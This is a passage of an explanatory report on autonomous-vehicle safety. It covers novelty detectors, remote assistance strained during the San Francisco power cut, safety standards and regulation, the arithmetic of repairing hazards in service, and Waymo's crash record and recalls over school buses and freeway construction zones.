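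| Images | No monitor | Best standard novelty detector | New monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 64.3% | 65.5% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

On familiar images, the new monitor cuts the share of people missed by more than half, while the standard novelty detectors barely help. In bad weather it cuts the share by only 16%. The weather result is more relevant to driving than the average, which includes cartoons, sketches, paintings, crafts and tattoos. The paper concludes that the detector finds 85% of people in both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image, but its results support this only for familiar ones. The monitor learned from failures its makers had already labelled, and it helps much less with failures of a new kind.

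After recognising an unfamiliar scene, the car must choose a safe response. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes several ways to do this. In one, software calculates which states the car could soon reach and hands control to a simpler safety controller if any of them is dangerous. Others use large general-purpose AI models to choose or devise a fallback. One, FORTRESS, accepts a new fallback only if it keeps the robot away from known failure states, so this check does not protect against unknown ones.

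Stopping is the usual fallback, but a stationary car can also cause harm. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake, flood or fire. Making the monitor more sensitive will therefore prevent some collisions but cause more obstructions.

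### Remote assistance

A car that stops because its software cannot determine how to proceed can request help from a remote human assistant. At most companies, these assistants advise the car but do not drive it. Koopman argues that robotaxis currently need remote assistants outside very narrow domains, and that their help is safe only under four conditions.

The car must first ask for help in time. This is difficult because machine learning models tend to be overconfident in situations they have not learned. A car that fails to detect a child has no basis for requesting help with that child. Waymo also does not design its help requests to prevent imminent collisions, and the car must avoid those on its own.

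The assistant must then understand the situation, which may require information from before the request. A person lying on the road may have tripped, or the car may have hit them. The car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.

A remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene, and also needs enough control over the vehicle to resolve the problem. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels more than 100 metres in ten seconds, so help usually comes too late for a moving car. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no remote assistant answered. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. When Waymo replied to the senator in February 2026, it had never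 used the tool outside training.

Finally, the assistant must decide correctly. Companies say their cars reject dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave it incorrect information. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected. But when it cannot tell whether a light is red and asks the assistant, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

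Remote assistance resolves a case only when all four conditions hold. If each condition holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones do, remote assistance resolves 66% of cases.

### When many cars ask at once

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives over four million miles a week. Each assistant therefore covers about 43 vehicles and 340 miles of driving per hour. The median one-way signal delay is 150 milliseconds to the American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, which is short compared with the time a person needs to understand the scene. In its reply to the senator, Waymo said that the total time for an answer averages "a matter of seconds" and that cars resolve most requests themselves before an assistant responds.

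None of the seven companies that Markey questioned disclosed how often its cars send requests for help. Waymo said only that requests per mile had fallen materially. Without the request rate, outsiders cannot tell whether 70 assistants leave much spare capacity.

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had too few remote assistants to answer its cars' requests promptly. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems in the first hours after lights began to fail around noon. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed, so some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

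Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve them after the others. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

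A simple calculation helps explain how a service can cope for hours and then fail within minutes. Suppose 800 cars each meet a dark signal after every minute of driving, and each request for help takes an assistant 30 seconds. If cars request help at one signal in ten, they make about 76 requests a minute. Seventy assistants can handle 140, so hardly any car waits for an assistant. If cars request help at every signal, the assistants can still handle only 140 requests a minute, and each car spends almost five minutes at a signal for every minute it drives.

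The waiting cars may also block one another. Stanford CIS points out that clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He wants companies to plan enough staff for such surges. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask less often. Both changes address power cuts, which are now a known hazard, but a different event that confuses the whole fleet could still overwhelm the assistants.

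### Better general reasoning

Driving models could also need less help if they were better at handling unfamiliar scenes. Developers could give them more general knowledge by first training them on large and varied collections of images, video and text. A model might then recognise that a person holding a loose stop sign is directing traffic, even if its driving data contained no such scene. One such improvement might help models handle thousands of rare hazards that no test fleet would ever find.

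Koopman is sceptical, writing that machine learning has no common sense and imitates it unevenly at best. People also meet situations they have never seen, but they can often sense that something is wrong and slow down while they work out what to do.

The robot systems that use large models to choose fallbacks show that engineers can build such reasoning into a machine, but not how many unfamiliar road hazards it would cover. The monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues tests more directly whether general visual knowledge carries over to new kinds of image, and the gain was only about five percentage points. When they replaced the original network with CLIP, a general-purpose network that is about five times larger and learned from images with captions, the share of people found in unfamiliar images fell from 34.2% to 32.6%.

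de Martino and colleagues found something similar when they tried a newer vision network in their road monitor. False alarms fell from 70% to 62% over the whole image but rose from 1.8% to 14.6% in the road area. These experiments concern vision, and a model that reasons about a scene might do better. It would still have to detect the child in the raincoat before it could reason about what the child might do.

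Waymo's falling request rate is weak evidence of better reasoning. Like a falling disengagement rate, it may reflect only fixes to common problems. It would also fall if the cars had become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Replaying old failures through a new model can be just as misleading. If two models are equally dangerous but fail in different scenes, each will pass nearly all the scenes in which the other failed. A fair comparison requires driving new miles with the new model and counting the hazards it meets. In the earlier example, the old software met a new hazard every 400,000 miles. A fleet would have to drive at least 2.4 million miles to show at 95% confidence that a new model meets them less than half as often, which would cost about $5 million at $2 a mile.

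## Releasing with hazards unfound and repairing them afterwards

Restricted roads, redundant sensors and remote assistance reduce the harm from unfound hazards, but a car that carries the public will still encounter some of them. Its developer has to decide how much uncertainty to accept at launch and how quickly engineers must fix the problems the fleet then finds.

### Two standards on the first day of service

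Under ISO 21448, a developer keeps shrinking the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains, and only then releases the car. The standard has a process for hazards that emerge later, but it presumes that the risk is already acceptable at release. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) doubt that a developer can reach acceptable risk by finding hazards if the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail.

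UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The standard allows a developer to expect the risk to be acceptable while admitting that this expectation is quite uncertain. In return, the developer has to track safety performance indicators, which are field measurements that test the claims in the safety case, and correct any problems they reveal. For example, if the safety case claims that the cars wait for stopped school buses, an indicator could be the number of stopped buses they pass per million miles.

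In practice, nobody can be sure of a new automated car's death rate when it is released, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than the American average takes 272 million miles without a death. Waymo has been driving without human drivers since at least 2021 and reached that mileage only in mid-2026. Developers therefore can't avoid the kind of doubt about deaths that UL 4600 allows, whichever standard they follow.

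UL 4600 has its own weakness. Koopman and Widen note that whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means, so a company could choose indicators that are easy to satisfy. They would require the car to meet several limits at once, as Koopman proposes for the acceptance criterion. They would also count a pattern of events as a risk, even if no single event is serious. By that definition, a fleet that keeps passing stopped school buses has a safety problem even if it has never hit a child.

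### What the law requires

Recent rules outside the United States cover safety both at release and afterwards. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a manufacturer to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must also monitor incidents, manage any safety gaps that appear, and update the cars.

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, imposes similar duties and suggests an acceptance criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, and demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take about 750 million miles without a death. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents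 to learn from them, not to assign blame.

American federal law does not require driving software to be approved before release. NHTSA tests specific features of conventional cars and can seek a recall when it finds a pattern of events that amounts to an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen point out that the agency has not historically weighed such a pattern against the vehicle's overall record, so a fleet with very few crashes can still face recalls.

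Companies must report crashes to NHTSA. Waymo describes a crash as any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, so a near miss doesn't count. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, the media report from Atlanta was the only report in its file. Under an order that covers only collisions, NHTSA will miss many hazards until somebody films them.

California goes further. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved new rules on April 28, 2026, after two rounds of revision listed in the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that companies must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Sierra Daily News adds that the rules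 set stricter criteria for safety readiness and require broader data reporting.

The mileage requirement can expose an incompetent car but reveals almost nothing about rare hazards. The vehicles in Koopman's two cases each start with one surprise per million miles, so either would have a 90% chance of completing both light-vehicle phases without meeting any. The reporting duties matter more because they continue as the fleet grows.

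### The arithmetic of repairing in service

If driverless cars did all American driving, they would cover about 3.3 trillion miles a year. In the many-hazards case, each of the 100,000 hazards occurs once per 100 billion miles, so the fleet would encounter each one 33 times a year, or about once every 11 days. If a repair takes a month, each hazard causes one surprise when the fleet first encounters it and another 2.75 (33/12) while engineers work on it. That makes 3.75 surprises per hazard and 375,000 in all.

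More generally, let there be N hazards with rate L per mile, a fleet that drives V miles a year, and repairs that take T years. If the fleet notices only a share p of its surprises, it suffers 1/p of them on average before engineers start work. If only a share q of repairs succeed, the cycle repeats 1/q times on average. The expected number of surprises before engineers have repaired everything is then

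N × (1/p + LVT) / q

The table changes one input at a time. In the first row, the fleet does all American driving, every surprise is noticed, and every hazard is repaired successfully within a month.

| Change | Few hazards: surprises | Many hazards: surprises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 275,100 | 375,000 |
| Repairs take a day | 9,100 | 109,000 |
| Fleet notices one surprise in ten | 276,000 | 1,275,000 |
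| Half of repairs fail | 550,000 | 750,000 |
| Fleet drives 200 million miles a year | 117 | 100,017 |

If one surprise in 100 is fatal, 375,000 surprises would cause 3,750 deaths, nearly all within five months. Human drivers kill about 15,000 people in five months at the 2025 rate. In the many-hazards case, then, even a sudden national release would on paper cause fewer deaths than human driving.

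However, this result depends on an impossible repair rate. The fleet would encounter 94% of the hazards in its first month, and no company could repair 94,000 hazards the next month. If engineers repaired 1,000 a month, the work would take more than eight years, and the fleet would encounter nearly 14 million surprises. The comparison also assumes that the car starts slightly safer than human drivers, which a developer cannot yet show.

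### Growing in stages

In the few-hazards case, almost all the surprises are repeats that happen while engineers work on a repair. A small fleet would have few repeats. At 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's pace in 2026, it would meet 117 surprises instead of 275,100. It would find nearly all the hazards within five years and could then grow safely.

Staged growth helps much less in the many-hazards case. The 100,000 first encounters happen at any fleet size, and the small fleet would take 500 years on average to meet a given hazard. A small first stage is still worthwhile because it shows which case the developer is in. After 100 million miles, or six months at this pace, the singletons in the two test records differ clearly. A developer whose surprises almost never repeat then knows that a larger fleet will keep meeting new hazards roughly in proportion to the miles it drives.

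Each stage also needs a limit on surprises, set in advance, at which the developer stops expanding the fleet or takes the cars off the road. If the developer expects at most one surprise per million miles and the stage lasts 10 million miles, a limit of 16 surprises would halt a fleet with exactly that rate about 5% of the time, and a fleet with twice that rate 84% of the time. A single rare hazard might add only a tenth of a surprise, on average, over the same distance, which is too little for a limit on the total to reveal. The developer therefore needs another limit for any hazard that recurs after its repair.

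Noticing surprises matters most when hazards are rare. In the many-hazards case, overlooking nine surprises in ten more than triples the total, because a hazard must occur ten times on average before anybody starts to repair it. The log must therefore include near misses and broken traffic rules as well as collisions. Koopman wants companies to repair an edge case the first time they see it, without waiting for an embarrassing news story, and notes that aviation did not reach its present safety by waiting for planes to crash.

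Confirming a repair takes longer than making one. The fleet must drive about three times the average distance between the hazard's earlier occurrences without meeting it again, according to the test-distance formula. For a hazard that occurs once per million miles, that is 3 million miles, which Waymo's fleet covers in less than a week. For one that occurs once per 100 billion miles, as in the many-hazards case, it is 300 billion miles, so engineers can test the repair only by replaying or simulating the scene.

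### When one event strikes many cars

These totals depend on surprises arriving one at a time, so that the first can serve as a warning, but some events reach many cars within minutes. If a hazard always strikes k cars at once, k cars are surprised before anyone can respond. The total in the many-hazards case then becomes N × (k + LVT), provided every surprise is noticed and every repair works. If k is 5 and repairs take a month, the total rises from 375,000 surprises to 775,000. A denser fleet has a larger k, so as the fleet grows, even the first encounter with a hazard produces more surprises.

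NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 entries by Waymo cars into freeway construction zones: one on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. The first six cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, and the other seven drove between cones that marked a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's safety committee began to review the Phoenix events on April 20. Restricting freeway driving after the first event could have prevented the five on April 19, but it would have come too late if all six had happened on the same day.

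Other events do not become more frequent as a fleet drives more miles. An earthquake that strikes a city once in 30 years will not come sooner because more cars are on the road, but if the fleet grows from 100 cars to 10,000 before it strikes, a hundred times as many cars will be exposed. Operating in many cities helps a developer find such hazards sooner, since each city may have its own power cut or flood, but only if the developer applies what it learns in one city to all of them.

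The harm can also grow faster than the number of cars. Traffic can usually pass one stationary car, but a row of them can close a street, as in the San Francisco power cut. Koopman and Widen describe an earlier case from the same city in 2023, when a concert overloaded the mobile network and stranded a group of Cruise cars on a street that had nothing to do with the concert. Multiplying the number of surprises by an average harm would underestimate the harm from such events.

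For these hazards, even a one-day repair is too slow, so the developer needs a way to stop or redirect the whole fleet within minutes. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that under the state's 2026 rules, when emergency officials order it, a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Koopman and Widen suggest a simpler rule that a fleet could apply by itself: avoid any road where another robotaxi has just got stuck. Neither measure requires knowing why the first car failed.

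### The crash record

Waymo has by far the longest driverless record. Its safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By comparison, all companies with permits in California drove just over 9 million test miles there in the year to November 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, and fewer than half of those were driverless.

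| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |

These figures include crashes regardless of fault. Waymo compares its crash reports with police records from the same counties and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury crash figure for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. The comparison covers only surface streets, does not account for time of day, and includes no city with much snow.

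The percentages depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's cars had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.86 in Los Angeles, but human drivers had 6.44 in Atlanta and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reductions are 87% and 65%. The reduction in injury crashes also varies by crash type. It is 96% at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions, which account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes.

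An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favors Waymo, but less strongly. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, but its figures cover a longer period and a narrower class of crash.

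Waymo's average crash rate has not visibly worsened as its service has grown. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 92% fewer serious ones than the human benchmark. By the end of March 2026, at 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) put the reductions at 82% and 94%. These totals are cumulative, so a small recent change might not show up in them, but a large one would. If the human benchmark stayed the same, the miles driven between the two reports must also have had about 82% fewer injury crashes.

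Cruise's record was much shorter and ended badly. Besides the case in which a car dragged a pedestrian, Koopman and Widen list several failures from 2023. One car hit the back of an articulated bus because its software had tracked the front half and ignored the rear. This is a good example of an unfound hazard, since buses and bends are both familiar and the software failed only because of how they combined. Other cars collided with a fire engine on an emergency call, pulled hanging power lines and barrier tape along a street, or got stuck in wet concrete. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of interference by robotaxis, though none definitively led to an injury.

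### Repairs that did not hold

Waymo's recalls look very different from its crash statistics.

| Hazardous situation | First known event | Repair or restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | September 22, 2025 | Software update, November 5–17 | Most known passes came after the update |
| Flooded fast roads | April 20, 2026 | Restrictions the same day | No final remedy when Waymo filed the recall |
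| Freeway construction zones | April 11, 2026 | Restrictions in April and May, software update in June | Eleven entries into closed lanes, October 1 to November 9 |

The school-bus fault came from an update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo's software had long been designed to avoid delaying buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as being in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million total miles that July, before the update introduced the fault, so those miles could not have revealed it.

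Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event within about a week of the release's broad deployment, and completing the repair took another eight weeks. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. The fleet received 12 citations, or about one per 1.2 million miles between the first and the last. At that rate, less than two weeks of driving should have been enough to show whether the repair had worked.

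The recall did not fully stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Austin's school district had counted about two dozen passes by January 2026, and Talk1370 describes another on March 25. A March 2026 *Wired* article that Koopman cites says a school district tried to help train the cars to stop for buses, without success. In November, NHTSA began examining whether the recall was adequate, because most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed the remedy (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)).

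None of the passes in the January count led to a collision, and Waymo's chief safety officer said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations that School Bus Fleet reports in Austin that school year. The Waymo car that passed a bus on January 12 after a remote assistant's wrong answer had been the first vehicle to stop for it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that six vehicles passed that bus, five of them without automated driving. We can't tell from these counts which group is safer without knowing the mileage each drove and the number of buses each met.

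The freeway repair failed more visibly. Waymo updated its software in June to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight, and began to resume freeway driving on June 25. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Soon afterwards, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic.

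On November 11, California's DMV barred the cars from the state's freeways, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps, and the order stands until Waymo shows that its corrections work (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo extended the pause to all five areas where it had offered freeway rides: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

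A second recall, filed at the same time, involved police officers directing traffic at intersections. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on November 6, before it filed the recall.

Restricting the cars was much faster than repairing them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from driving where and when the risk of such floods was high. Such restrictions seem to be the most practical form of repair, although they depend on forecasts and maps that may be wrong. They also keep the cars from driving the miles that would show whether the eventual software repair works.

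### A persistent tail or a growing one

One reading of this record is that Waymo's cars have a low total risk and a persistent tail of rare hazards. A larger fleet would then meet more of these hazards each month, and the public would see more incidents, even if each mile were as safe as before or safer. If the tail follows a power law with a = 0.5, doubling both the weekly mileage and the total mileage lowers the rate of new hazards per mile by 29% but raises the number of new hazards per week by 41%.

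Waymo has grown at about that pace. Its recall notices covered 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025), 3,067 that December and 4,488 in November 2026. Its weekly mileage doubled between autumn 2025 and early 2026. One would therefore expect the number of incidents to rise over that period even if safety had not declined.

On the other reading, growth adds hazards as well as miles, because the fleet starts driving in new cities, on faster roads and in worse weather. Koopman writes that more vehicles, more miles and more cities mean more exposure to edge cases, and that solving the problem is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. The freeway incidents support him, because years of driving on surface streets had revealed little about how the cars would behave at a closed freeway lane.

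The crash statistics cannot decide between these readings, because they hardly overlap with the recalls. They cover collisions on surface streets, whereas the freeway events happened elsewhere and involved no collisions, and the school-bus passes behind the 2025 recall involved none either. Waymo argues that its crash rate would not be so low if its cars could not handle challenging situations. Its examples are pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights, which it says happen regularly at its scale. That is good evidence about frequent hazards but says little about rare ones. (Frequent ones can still cause harm: in January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who crossed between stopped vehicles in Santa Monica. The Santa Monica Daily Press reports that it was travelling at 17 mph when it braked.)

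The recalls are also weaker evidence of a heavy tail than they seem. Waymo knew about school buses, roadworks, floods and police officers, which are all in the handbook for learner drivers, but it had not found the particular causes of its cars' failures. The school-bus passes had at least two causes, a faulty prediction and a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The construction-zone entries also had at least two, since some cars failed to recognise the zone and others gave priority to avoiding something else. If familiar situations keep producing failures with new causes, a few situations can contain many separate hazards. If instead the same few causes persisted because the repairs were poor, the tail may be light. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* says only that the December recall did not fully fix the problem, which is consistent with both explanations.

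For surface streets, the stable crash rate suggests that total risk is low, although the size of the tail is unknown. For freeways, the evidence favours the second reading, and the new hazards came more from a new kind of road than from additional miles. A count of new causes per million miles, by road type and software release, would test both conclusions, but Waymo's public data do not include one.

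### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. Its 271.3 million miles almost equal the 272 million required of a fleet with no deaths. But one death would raise the requirement to 431 million miles, and two to 573 million. At just over 4 million miles a week, the fleet would reach 431 million around the spring of 2027 and 573 million towards the end of that year.

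The national rate is also the wrong comparison for this fleet. It covers driving on freeways, on rural roads and in snow, while Waymo's figures come from surface streets in five urban areas. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar objection, since the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. A suitable benchmark would be the number of deaths per mile on the same streets. If that is lower than the national rate, the required distance grows.

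Serious crashes provide better evidence because there are more of them. A 95% reduction with 55 crashes avoided implies about 3 serious or fatal crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Given such a small count, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The death rate on those streets is therefore probably lower too, unless the cars' serious crashes are much more often fatal than those of human drivers. A heavy tail of unfamiliar, high-speed hazards could cause this, and three crashes are too few to rule that out.

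Pooling all the software releases is also a problem because a passenger rides with only the current one. Waymo defends pooling by pointing out that researchers also pool several manufacturers' versions of automatic emergency braking, which is reasonable for measuring a technology's average effect. If Waymo replaced its driving software completely every three months, each version would cover about 50 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show only that its death rate is at most six per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the national rate.
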